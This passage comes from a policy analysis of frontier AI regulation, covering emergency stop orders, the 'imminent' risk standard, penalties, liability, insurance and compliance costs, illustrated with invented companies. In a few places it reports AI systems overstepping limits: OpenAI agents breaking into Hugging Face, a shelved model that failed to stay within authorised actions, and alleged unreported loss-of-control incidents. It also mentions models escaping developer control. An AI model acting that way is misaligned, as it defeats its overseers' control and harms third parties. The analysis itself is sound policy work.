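| 15 May | The IVO determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 18 May | Last day for the IVO to refer the matter to the Secretary |
| 19 May | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 20 May | Cedar can't launch |
| 29 May | Last day for Cedar to ask for a hearing |
| 28 June | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
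| 2 July | Last full day for the Secretary to issue a final order, after which Cedar can go to court |
| 30 September | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

Cedar could lose more than four months, and wait about six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. It would probably lose less time than that, because the order has to describe any correction that would remove the danger. Cedar could add a filter, show that it worked and apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. Cedar might also avoid an order by agreeing to postpone the launch.

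But the stop could fail if Cedar's IVO did not make a referral in time. An IVO has to report only once every six months, so Cedar's might not be testing anything that week. If it considered the danger serious but not imminent, it would have seven days to file a supplemental report withdrawing its earlier favourable finding, so the report would be due on 22 May, two days after the launch. Even if it suspected an imminent risk, it could take several days to decide, because the 72-hour deadline for a referral runs from its determination, not from the test result. If it was afraid of losing Cedar as a client, it would have a reason to delay.

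The Secretary might also do nothing, since the bill creates no duty to act on a referral, as the Canary Institute's analysis, *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), points out. The analysis adds that only the top tier, roughly five companies, has an assessor with a duty to make a referral. Birch has no IVO, so it could launch the same model without anyone having to warn the Secretary. The Institute also notes that officials couldn't issue subpoenas or demand documents, so they would struggle to confirm a rumour about Birch's model in five days.

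A provisional order could also lapse because the Secretary was slow. If a developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order only after the department has decided the case, and only while the provisional order is still in force. Suppose Cedar asked for a hearing on 29 May and the Secretary hadn't decided by 3 July. The provisional order would lapse, the Secretary couldn't issue a final one, and a new provisional order would need materially different facts. Cedar could then launch a model that the department still considered dangerous. The drafters may not have intended this, since the bill is supposed to prevent a catastrophe. Congress could let the provisional order continue for a week or two if a hearing overran.

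Delay would matter most if Cedar planned to publish the weights. An order served on 21 May would bind Cedar, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them, but it wouldn't recover copies that others had downloaded the day before.

### The same finding before a judge

Under Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, according to CNA. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. If Cedar's evaluator finished on 15 May and reported on 18 May, government lawyers would have two days to write the request, find an expert to swear to the danger and persuade the judge.

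Judges can act within hours in an emergency. The draft may set its own timetable, but under the ordinary federal rules a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period. An order granted on 19 May could therefore last until 16 June. The judge would have to hold a fuller hearing before then to keep the model off the market for longer.

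This procedure shares some weaknesses with the FRONTIER Act. An evaluator that hadn't finished its assessment would have nothing to report, and the department could choose not to ask for an order. Requiring a judge's approval adds another way for the stop to fail. A judge with no technical training might have one day to choose between the evaluator's account and Cedar's, and much of the evidence about biological weapons could be classified. If the judge wanted more time and didn't suspend the model in the meantime, Cedar would launch it.

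In return, the developer would get a decision from someone who doesn't answer to the president, which matters to a company like Anthropic that has quarrelled with the administration. Anthropic would clearly benefit from a rule that makes stopping a release harder, but the concern about political misuse could still be valid.

Under American law, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must go to federal court to act against a product as imminently hazardous, but the health secretary can suspend approval of a drug on similar grounds without asking a judge first. Food law has a useful compromise, which lets the FDA detain suspect food for up to 20 days, or 30 if it needs the time to start a court case.

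Congress could copy this by letting the Commerce Secretary stop a model for ten days and requiring a judge's approval for a longer stop. In Cedar's case, the Secretary could still act on 19 May, before the launch, but the dispute would reach a judge by 29 May instead of early July. The department would have to prepare its evidence faster, which seems fair when it has stopped a product that may be worth billions of dollars.

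### What "imminent" means

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill both permit stopping a release only when the risk is imminent, and they set the same thresholds for casualties and damage, but the draft covers fewer ways of causing such harm. Under the draft, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. The draft apparently would not cover a model that gave serious help with a nerve agent, although the FRONTIER Act would.

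The argument for such a high standard is that it protects ordinary releases. Officials couldn't stop a model because its answers annoyed the president or because it competed with a company they liked. Developers could plan launches without worrying that a mediocre test result would lead to an order to stop a release. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading AI companies recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, which suggests that officials would rarely have reason to use the power. But the standard concerns future harm, and an incident that hurt nobody can still be good evidence that the next one will be worse.

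The case against the standard is that a test before release can show what a model can do, but hardly ever that someone is about to use it to do harm. Suppose Cedar's model would raise the chance of a biological attack that killed a million people from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 1,000. During the 45 days of a provisional order, the added chance of an attack would be about 1 in 9,000, and no honest expert could swear that an attack was imminent. Yet the model would add 900 expected deaths a year, and nearly a 1% chance of an attack over ten years. The evidence for keeping it off the market could therefore be very strong even with almost no evidence that an attack was imminent.

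The wording of the FRONTIER Act may avoid this problem. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, the risk must be present or near, but the catastrophe could be years away. Cedar's model would probably qualify, but so would any other model with a material chance of contributing to 50 deaths at some point, and the word "imminent" would add almost nothing. On a stricter reading, the deaths themselves must be close, and Cedar could launch. In its section-by-section summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan repeats the definition without saying which reading the sponsors intended.

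Judges have sometimes accepted a loose reading of similar words. In 1972 the federal appeals court in Washington, which would also hear appeals under the FRONTIER Act, said a pesticide could be an "imminent hazard" even if there was no crisis. It was enough that serious harm was substantially likely during the year or two that a full proceeding would take. In 1977 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, suspended the diabetes drug phenformin as an imminent hazard because it could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. He gave doctors 90 days to move patients to other treatments, and a federal judge refused to block the suspension.

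These cases are of limited help to the Commerce Department. Doctors had prescribed phenformin for years, so Califano could point to patients who had died. An unreleased model has no such record, and Cedar's lawyers would say that the department was guessing. Congress should therefore settle the question in the statute. It could let the decision-maker stop a model whose release would create a material risk of irreversible catastrophe, whether or not the catastrophe was imminent. This standard would suit the release of weights especially well.

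In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said the government should be able to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", and didn't mention imminence. A spokesperson has said that the October draft represents the June proposals, but the draft looks narrower on this point.

### The suspension of June 2026

The government has already stopped two frontier models without any of these procedures. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic to let foreign nationals use Fable 5, one of its most capable models. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign countries and people. A public service can't easily exclude every foreign national, and Bullock says the order in practice required Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone.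 The News International reports that Anthropic halted access to two models that day and that access returned on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the restrictions.

The episode shows that the government can stop a released model without a law written for AI. President Trump seems content with that, and Reuters reported that in September he called existing powers adequate. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the suspension shows they are inadequate. He objects that officials improvised the procedure after apparently being caught by surprise. He doesn't claim that the suspension was necessarily wrong, since people disagree about how serious the vulnerability behind it was.

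The FRONTIER Act would have given Anthropic written reasons, the evidence against it and a hearing, but it might not have ended the suspension of the company's models any sooner. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 12 June, the Secretary could have taken until 12 July to decide, by which time the actual suspension was over. An application to lift the order would have been quicker, with an answer due by 26 June.

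The act would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. However, officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as a serious but not imminent danger to national security. They would then face fewer procedural limits despite claiming less danger. Anthropic's draft, as reported, has a broader ban on suspensions by any other department, agency or officer. If Congress wants one procedure for stopping models, the broader ban is better, though it would need an exception for ordinary law enforcement.

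### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers sometimes stop a release themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

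This is evidence for a light touch. OpenAI gave up a launch in a very competitive market without an order from anyone. It also acted on a fault well below the legal thresholds, since nothing in the report suggests that the model was close to causing 50 deaths. The government would probably have had no case for stopping the launch under Anthropic's draft or the strict reading of the FRONTIER Act.

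But OpenAI shelved the model in unusual circumstances. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and it was facing investigations and a lot of bad press. Another developer with the same test results, or OpenAI in a quieter year, might have released the model. One shelved model also doesn't show how often developers act on bad results, because a company that ignores them has no reason to announce it. Supporters of regulation told the Associated Press that leaving these decisions to companies is too risky, partly because newer models do more work autonomously and reveal less of their reasoning. If that makes internal tests less informative, even a cautious company will sometimes release a model it would have shelved had it known more.

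### Licensing under another name, or only advice

Some critics object that any power to stop releases amounts to licensing. If Cedar can launch only when officials don't object, its lawyers will tell it to consult them first. A hint that the Secretary had "concerns" could then delay a launch for weeks, with no finding, no hearing and nothing to appeal. The June suspension makes this more than a theoretical worry, and Bullock, who wants Congress to legislate, calls it a de facto licensing regime. The administration is evidently sensitive to the charge, since Trump's order on voluntary testing disclaims any licensing. The objection is strongest against Representative Gottheimer's bill, which, MeriTalk reports, would generally tie release to the National Security Agency's recommendations.

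The objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. If five developers make 55 releases and notable changes a year, a licensing system requires them to earn 55 favourable decisions. Under a stop power that the government uses once a year, officials have to make and defend one unfavourable decision, and the other 54 releases and changes go ahead even if the department is understaffed, distracted or hostile. Informal pressure would still be a problem. The FRONTIER Act's rule against other restrictions might be broad enough to cover a private threat, but Cedar would have to prove that an official made the threat and then sue the department that regulates it.

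Others argue that without a power to stop releases, a testing mandate produces only advice, because a developer that found its model dangerous could still sell it. Bullock made a similar criticism of the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Under that draft, a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have had to act meaningfully on the auditor's recommendations. The FRONTIER Act added emergency orders but left a large gap for dangers that are not imminent. If the IVO found Cedar's safeguards inadequate but the danger not imminent, Cedar would have to respond in writing and publish a redacted report, but it could still launch.

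Advice can have some force, as OpenAI's decision suggests. A developer that ignores a bad test result takes a legal risk and may lose customers and investors. These pressures are weaker on a company that will run out of money unless it launches than on a rich one with a reputation to protect, and they come too late if the first accident is a catastrophe. So a mandate needs some power to stop a release, though not necessarily one that officials can use whenever they are worried.

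Congress could create a short automatic hold for cases that don't meet the standard for an emergency order. The law would list in advance a few test results that trigger the hold, such as a model giving serious help with a biological weapon beyond what people could get from public sources. If CAISI or a licensed assessor obtained one of these results, the developer would have to wait 14 days before release. During that time, the Commerce Department could ask a judge for a longer stop on the ground that the release would create a material and irreversible risk of catastrophe. The official would first determine whether the tester got a listed result, which is much easier than judging whether a disaster is imminent.

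If tests wrongly triggered a two-week hold for 5% of 55 releases and changes a year, two or three launches would be late, for a total delay of about 39 days across the industry. The critics could fairly call this licensing for the models that failed, but the government would have to go to court to keep those models off the market for longer than two weeks, and developers of the others wouldn't need permission.

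## Penalties, liability and whether they deter

A developer that skips a required test, or launches during a hold, can still profit from the breach if the fine is small or officials never find out. Under the condition for deterrence given earlier, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968, the probability of having to pay (*p*) times the penalty (*F*) must exceed the gain from the breach (*G*). All three are easy to misjudge. Before a company pays, someone has to notice the breach, a prosecutor has to bring a case and a court has to agree. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 60% and 70%, *p* is only 21%. *F* is the penalty a court would actually impose, which is usually below the maximum and may come years later. *G* is extra profit, which is much smaller than revenue. A company that launches a month early by skipping its tests gains a month of whatever profit the new model adds,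 plus the money it saves on testing.

### The penalties in each law

| Law or proposal | Penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | New York's attorney general |
| SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same, plus $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement | Illinois's attorney general; a state agency for the daily penalty |
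| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for not registering; up to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order | The US attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in, except for emergency orders |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million a day | Presumably the Justice Department |
| EU AI Act (fines since August 2026) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |
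| Anthropic's June framework (proposal) | Rises with repeated violations and with global annual revenue; no figures | A government agency |

SB 53's penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), applies to large developers that fail to publish a required document, make a prohibited false statement, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) covers the same breaches, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* adds failing to get an audit. None of these clauses applies to smaller developers. Alder, the invented company with little revenue, has to report incidents under SB 53, but the penalty clause sets no fine for failing to do so. The FRONTIER Act would let the government fine any frontier developer.

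The American penalties used to be much larger. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and 30% for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If that computing cost $1 billion, the first fine could have been $100 million. The California State Assembly records that SB 53 originally had a maximum fine of $10 million. New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million in a 2026 amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

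Small fines are arguably reasonable while the duties are vague, because a company that risks a ruinous fine for misjudging what "appropriate" testing means may delay harmless models or write a framework that promises nothing. This argument doesn't apply to clear breaches, such as when a company promises 30 days of testing and does none.

### A developer with $47 billion in revenue

Dogwood, a fourth invented company, has revenue of $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. Anthropic gave the same annualised figure for itself in May 2026. A fine of $1 million a day would be less than 1% of Dogwood's revenue, an amount it takes in about 11 minutes to earn. A fine at the EU's 3% rate would be about $1.4 billion.

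Suppose Dogwood's framework promises 30 days of outside tests before each launch, and Dogwood launches a new model without them. The model adds 5% to its revenue and half of that is profit, so 30 extra days of sales are worth about $97 million. Dogwood also saves $3 million on the tests, so *G* is about $100 million. To deter this breach, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million if *p* is 50%, and $1 billion if *p* is 10%.

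| Penalty | Size | Expected cost if *p* is 10% | Expected cost if *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, repeat violation | $3 million | $0.3 million | $1.5 million |
| FRONTIER Act, 30 days | $30 million | $3 million | $15 million |
| Hawley-Blumenthal minimum, 30 days | $30 million | $3 million | $15 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% of revenue | $1.41 billion | $141 million | $705 million |

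The European fine would deter Dogwood whenever *p* was above about 7%, but the American fines in the table wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to pay. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the Hawley-Blumenthal fine as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That seems wrong for a company of Dogwood's size, although the penalty clause, as reproduced on congress.wiki, sets a minimum but no maximum, so a court could impose more.

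The fine under the FRONTIER Act depends on how a court counts the days. Dogwood's lawyers would argue that it broke its promise once, on launch day, and owes at most $1 million. The government would argue that the breach continued until Dogwood ran the tests. On the government's reading, the fine could reach $365 million if Dogwood never ran them and officials found out after a year. That would deter Dogwood if *p* was 50%, which makes the expected cost $183 million, but not if *p* was 10%. Congress could settle this by stating that a skipped test is a continuing breach until the developer completes it, so that a company would owe more the longer it hid the breach.

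The European result is also less certain because regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. EU privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. In May 2023 Ireland's data regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, a record at the time, but only about 1.1% of its revenue for the previous year. A fine of 1.1% would cost Dogwood about $517 million, which would still deter the breach if *p* was 50%, but not if *p* was 10%.

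Better detection therefore deters as much as a much larger fine. If officials raised *p* from 10% to 50% with the records, re-tests and whistleblower channels described earlier, the fine needed to deter Dogwood would fall from 2.1% of its revenue to 0.4%. Judges would also find the smaller fine easier to accept. At 10%, the fine has to be ten times what the company gained, which can look excessive for a single skipped test.

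### Reputation and personal liability

Dogwood might test its model even if the fine was too small to deter it from skipping the test, because customers and investors could leave if they learned that it hadn't tested. The evidence on how much reputation adds to legal penalties is mixed. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American firms that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts, and estimated in 2008 that damage to reputation cost the firms more than seven times as much as all the legal penalties. But in 2005 Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found almost no such effect for firms that broke environmental laws, whose shares lost about as much value as the firms lost in legal penalties.

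A plausible explanation is that investors and customers punish a firm more for cheating them than for harming strangers. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers. Business customers might still worry about a supplier that skips safety tests, but it would be unwise to count on reputational damage to make up for a small fine.

A small fine might even reduce compliance. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when day-care centres in Haifa introduced small fines for parents who collected their children late, lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fines. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra child care. Companies may respond differently, but a manager who now tests because the law requires it could start to see a $1 million fine as the price of an early launch.

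The formula also treats the company as one person, but a manager decides to skip the test and the shareholders pay the fine. The manager may get a bonus for the launch and leave before the case reaches court. Personal liability addresses this directly. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order, or directs someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison. The prison term probably matters more to an executive than the $10 million a day the company would owe.

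The bill has no personal penalty for skipping a test or hiding a result. Existing federal law fills part of the gap by making it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency. That law could apply to a false incident report, but not to a truthful report of poor testing. Anthropic proposes that each developer name the officer responsible for its framework and certify every year that it has complied, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. If the named officer had to sign that certificate and could be personally fined for a false one, the person best placed to stop a breach would have a financial reason to do so.

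### Who brings the case

A state attorney general must sue to collect fines under the three state laws. The main exception is Illinois's $1,000-a-day fine, which a state agency can impose after a hearing. The New York and Illinois laws give private citizens no right to sue over a breach. California lets whistleblowers sue if a developer violates their rights, and shifts legal fees to help them afford a lawyer, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

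Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department couldn't fine anyone itself. Penalties would require a lawsuit, which the US attorney general could bring. State attorneys general who had opted in to receive developers' reports could also sue for the ordinary penalties, normally after sending the federal government a copy of the complaint. Letting states sue is a useful precaution, since the US attorney general answers to the president and might be reluctant to sue a company the president liked.

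But the precaution works only if the federal government doesn't sue. Once the US attorney general sues, states can't start a case against the same company over the same violations, and any case they have already started must pause unless a court dismisses the federal case without a binding resolution. The attorney general could therefore settle with Dogwood for $500,000 and probably end the states' cases as well. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the states object before a judge approves a settlement.

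Funding is another weakness. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes how little the bill does to set up the office that would implement it. The bill provides for an under secretary of commerce and for fees to cover the cost of registration, but sets aside nothing for investigators. If the office had few staff, *p* would be low whatever the size of the fine.

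The European Commission can itself fine a developer for breaking the AI Act's rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. It must first give the developer a chance to respond. The developer can appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Enforcement has barely begun, with no reported fines by early December 2026 for breaches of the testing and disclosure duties in any of these laws. The Commission was still asking questions, and Illinois won't require audits until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

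California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much a fine can depend on how a court counts violations. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI left more than 50 loss-of-control incidents out of its public reports. The maximum fine would be more than $50 million if a court treated each omission as a separate breach of SB 53, but $1 million if it treated them all as one misleading statement. Many of the incidents may fall outside SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident.

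### Escalating sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and become harsher only if a company doesn't cooperate. A regulator might move from a warning letter to a civil penalty, then to prosecution, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's licence. They drew the sanctions as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. Companies respond to the warning letter because they know harsher sanctions could follow.

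This approach suits a light-touch law in most ways. It spares a company that misread a new rule, and the agency saves its lawyers for companies that resist. But a light-touch law has no licence to revoke, so the pyramid lacks its top sanction. In New York and Illinois the pyramid is very short, with penalties rising from $1 million to $3 million. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million a day, but little beyond that unless the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

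The bill's most useful higher step is the injunction, a court order to comply. If Dogwood refused to hire an auditor, the attorney general could ask a judge to order it to, and the judge could keep raising the fines for contempt of court until the company obeyed. An injunction works well against a company that is still refusing to act, but it does less about a launch that has already happened.

For past breaches, Congress could use one of Anthropic's suggested remedies, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation. A fixed delay would work similarly. Unlike with a fine, nobody would have to estimate the developer's profits, because the developer loses more from a delay when the launch is worth more. Dogwood gained 30 days of early sales, so if its next model is worth about as much as this one, a 30-day delay would roughly cancel that gain. The delay would have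 to be longer to allow for the breaches that officials miss, about 60 days if *p* was 50% and about 300 if *p* was 10%.

A reasonable sequence would be a written notice with 14 days to correct the breach, then daily fines, then a fine linked to revenue, and then a court-ordered delay to the next launch. A company that falsified a test should start at one of the later steps. Escalation also takes time and more than one breach, and a dangerous model might cause serious harm before the later steps apply. Officials can impose these sanctions before a catastrophe if they find the breach soon enough, but the sanctions wouldn't compensate anyone after one, because the fines go to the government and would leave Dogwood with less money to pay its victims.

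### Liability for harm

American law already lets people sue a company whose carelessness injures them. A lawsuit comes only after the harm, but the threat of one can make a company more careful beforehand, including about dangers that no regulator thought to list. Dogwood could pay for the smallest catastrophe that meets the legal definition, since $1 billion in damage is about eight days of its revenue, but a catastrophe that cost $1 trillion would bankrupt it.

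As the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1986, a company that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a $500 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which prevents $1 billion in expected harm. If Dogwood could pay at most $400 billion before going bankrupt, the precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $400 million, so it would refuse to take it. Alder, with perhaps $1 billion in assets, would refuse to spend more than $1 million on the same reduction in risk. So liability works worst on a small company with a dangerous model, which the revenue thresholds also tend to exempt.

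Victims would usually have to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused their injuries. This could be difficult if a terrorist had used the model, and New York's law expressly leaves a developer free to argue that someone else was responsible. A breach of a testing mandate could help victims prove carelessness, because many courts treat breaking a safety law as evidence of carelessness, or even as proof of it. Developers would then have another reason not to skip a test, since doing so would weaken their defence in any later lawsuit.

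OpenAI's blueprint supports liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the blueprint states this as a single principle and never defines "severe risk", so Congress would have to write the standard, and much of the force of the rest of the scheme depends on it.

### Compliance as a defence

A safe harbour protects a company from lawsuits if it followed the rules. It rewards compliance before any harm occurs, and it could persuade a company to accept tests that it would otherwise resist. But if the tests missed a danger, the victims would bear the loss even if the company could afford to pay. A full safe harbour would also remove the legal reason to take even inexpensive precautions beyond the rules.

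American law usually lets a company use its compliance as evidence of care, which a jury can accept or reject. California chose this approach for audits in SB 813. Anthropic's framework would favour victims somewhat more, because compliance with a federal law would give a developer no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability under state law. Illinois lets developers satisfy its law by following equivalent federal rules but leaves people's other legal remedies in place. The European Commission considers a developer's commitments under the code of practice when it sets a fine.

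Treating compliance as evidence of care seems right while the tests are immature. A developer that ran every available test and shared the results would have a good argument that it had been careful, but it still couldn't ignore a danger its own engineers had found. A safe harbour would be easier to justify for a mature test of a narrow danger, such as a known method of attacking a particular kind of software.

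### Insurance

An insurer can act before a catastrophe by refusing cover, or charging more for it, if a company hasn't tested its model. Insurers could therefore enforce testing at little public cost, but the effect may be small. Suppose an insurer covers Dogwood for up to $10 billion, and believes that skipping the tests would raise the yearly chance of a full claim from 0.1% to 0.2%. It would add about $10 million to the premium, a tenth of what Dogwood gains by launching early. The insurer would also be largely guessing at those chances.

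After a catastrophe, the insurer would pay only up to the policy's limit. American nuclear power shows how much a compulsory scheme can cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, the operator of each large plant must carry private insurance, currently about $500 million per site. After a serious accident, all the operators would have to contribute to a pool that brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators are not liable beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any further losses.

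A similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But the nuclear pool draws on more than 90 reactors, so five developers would each have to contribute over $3 billion to match it. Dogwood could pay its share with about 25 days of revenue, but the whole pool would still cover only a small part of the cost of a pandemic. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers to carry any insurance.

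### Exclusion from government purchasing

The government can also stop buying from a developer that breaks the rules. This works before a catastrophe and doesn't require proof of harm. If federal agencies provided 2% of Dogwood's revenue, and half of that was profit, losing their business for a year would cost Dogwood $470 million, nearly five times its gain from skipping the tests. But excluding a developer doesn't compensate victims.

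The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the purchasing rule in OpenAI's blueprint depends on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. Until they do, the government could require something simpler, such as a signed statement that the developer ran the tests in its framework. A false statement could then make the developer liable under the False Claims Act, under which a company that knowingly deceives the government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A private person who reveals the fraud can bring the case and keep up to 30% of what the government recovers. That reward would give Dogwood's employees a strong reason to report a skipped test, so the Act would raise *p* as well as *F*.

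Officials may hesitate to exclude a company whose model the armed forces or the tax authorities depend on. They may also exclude a company for the wrong reasons. The Pentagon banned Anthropic in February 2026 when there was no testing mandate to enforce, and a future administration could use a supposed testing breach to justify excluding a company over a political dispute. A statute should therefore list the breaches that lead to exclusion, give the company a prompt hearing, and end the exclusion once it completes the missing tests.

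## What the duties cost and who pays

Dogwood saved only $3 million by skipping its tests, but it earned another $97 million by launching a month early. For a company of that size, the main cost of a testing mandate is the revenue lost to delay. For a much smaller developer, the main cost might be the tests themselves, because they cost about the same while the developer has less revenue to lose.

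### What each part costs

There seems to be no official estimate of what a frontier developer would spend to comply with any of the American laws or bills. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost after a full committee approves it, and the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in September. The best available figures come from similar work.

The cost of computing for automated tests is the easiest to measure. In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs across nine models, or less than $2 a run. Tests of dangerous abilities often involve much longer tasks and cost more, but skilled people are probably the larger expense. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a new set of filters. It estimated that participants spent 3,700 hours trying, and it paid $55,000 in prizes.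 Most participants were paid nothing. At $200 an hour, the 3,700 hours would have cost $740,000.

Nobody knows what a frontier AI audit will cost once the law requires one. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that listed companies' audit fees rose by a median of $219,000 in the year they lost their exemption from an outside audit of their financial controls. Far fewer firms can audit a frontier developer than can audit financial controls, so the first AI audits will probably cost more.

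The nearest estimate for legal and reporting work comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission, which put the cost of setting up a quality-management system under the AI Act at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. That duty applies to high-risk uses such as recruitment software, so the figures are only a rough guide. California reduces some of this work by letting a developer's existing system card serve as its transparency report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). But large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every quarter. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* objects that they must do this even when nothing has changed.

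The cost of exposing trade secrets is unknown, partly because a company may never learn that a rival copied its methods. California limits the exposure by letting developers redact trade secrets and by keeping incident reports and internal risk summaries out of public records. This shifts some of the burden to the public, who learn less. OpenAI's blueprint allows redaction on similar grounds, which the Institute for Security and Technology considers broad enough to cover almost anything.

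The table shows how good the evidence is for each cost, and the figure assumed in the comparison that follows.

| Cost | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and computing for tests | Partly measured | $3 million per launch: 12 specialists for four months at $500,000 a year each, plus $1 million of computing |
| Outside audit | Measured only for financial controls | $1 million a year |
| Legal and reporting work | Estimated for a different European duty | $1 million a year: four staff at $250,000 each |
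| Delay to release | Estimated from revenue | 30 days |
| Exposure of secrets | Unknown | Left out |
| The agency's budget | Proposed in a draft bill | $100 million a year, counted separately |

### The same mandate for two companies

Elm, a fifth invented company, has $600 million in annual revenue, which puts it just inside California's large tier. Suppose Elm and Dogwood each launch one new model a year, each model adds 5% to its developer's revenue, and the tests delay each launch by the full 30 days.

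| | Elm | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $600 million | $47 billion |
| Tests for one launch, as a share of revenue | 0.5% | 0.006% |
| Tests, audit and reporting ($5 million), as a share of revenue | 0.83% | 0.011% |
| Revenue postponed by a 30-day wait | $2.5 million | $193 million |
| Larger cost | Tests, audit and reporting | Delay |

The fixed costs take about 78 times as large a share of Elm's revenue as of Dogwood's. They would be negligible for Dogwood, but the wait postpones almost 40 times as much revenue as Dogwood spends on compliance. Elm spends about twice as much on compliance as the wait postpones in its revenue.

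The result for Elm depends heavily on how much revenue the new model adds. A young company may have only one product, and a better version could increase its revenue by half. The wait would then postpone about $25 million in revenue, five times the compliance bill. Delay costs Elm more than compliance once a new model adds more than about 10% to its revenue. For Dogwood the threshold is 0.13%, so delay is the larger cost in almost any realistic case.

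The 30-day wait may only postpone Dogwood's revenue. If its model sells for a year whenever it launches, the year's extra revenue arrives 30 days late, which costs about $19 million at an interest rate of 10%. If a rival's launch will end the model's sales on a fixed date, Dogwood loses the whole $193 million in revenue, or about $97 million in profit. Customers also go without the better model for a month.

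A 30-day test may also add fewer than 30 days to the schedule, because the government can test a model while the developer finishes its own checks. OpenAI released GPT-4 about six months after training it, which would have left enough time for such a test. But in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its latest models to days. A mandate would delay a company that tests for only days much more than one that already tests for a month.

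The number of tests matters even more to Elm than their price. If it made ten notable changes a year and had to spend another $3 million testing each, its total bill would rise to $35 million, or almost 6% of its revenue. Limiting new tests to what a change affects, as suggested earlier, would therefore help small developers most.

Having no mandate can also be expensive. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that informal negotiations ended the government's June suspension of Anthropic's models, and cites legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential regulation less stable than a statute. Anthropic's losses aren't public, but if two suspended models brought in 20% of Dogwood's revenue, a 19-day suspension would cost it about $490 million in sales, two and a half times the revenue postponed by the 30-day wait. A statute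 would reduce that risk only if it also limited the government's other powers to suspend a model.

### Paying for the agency

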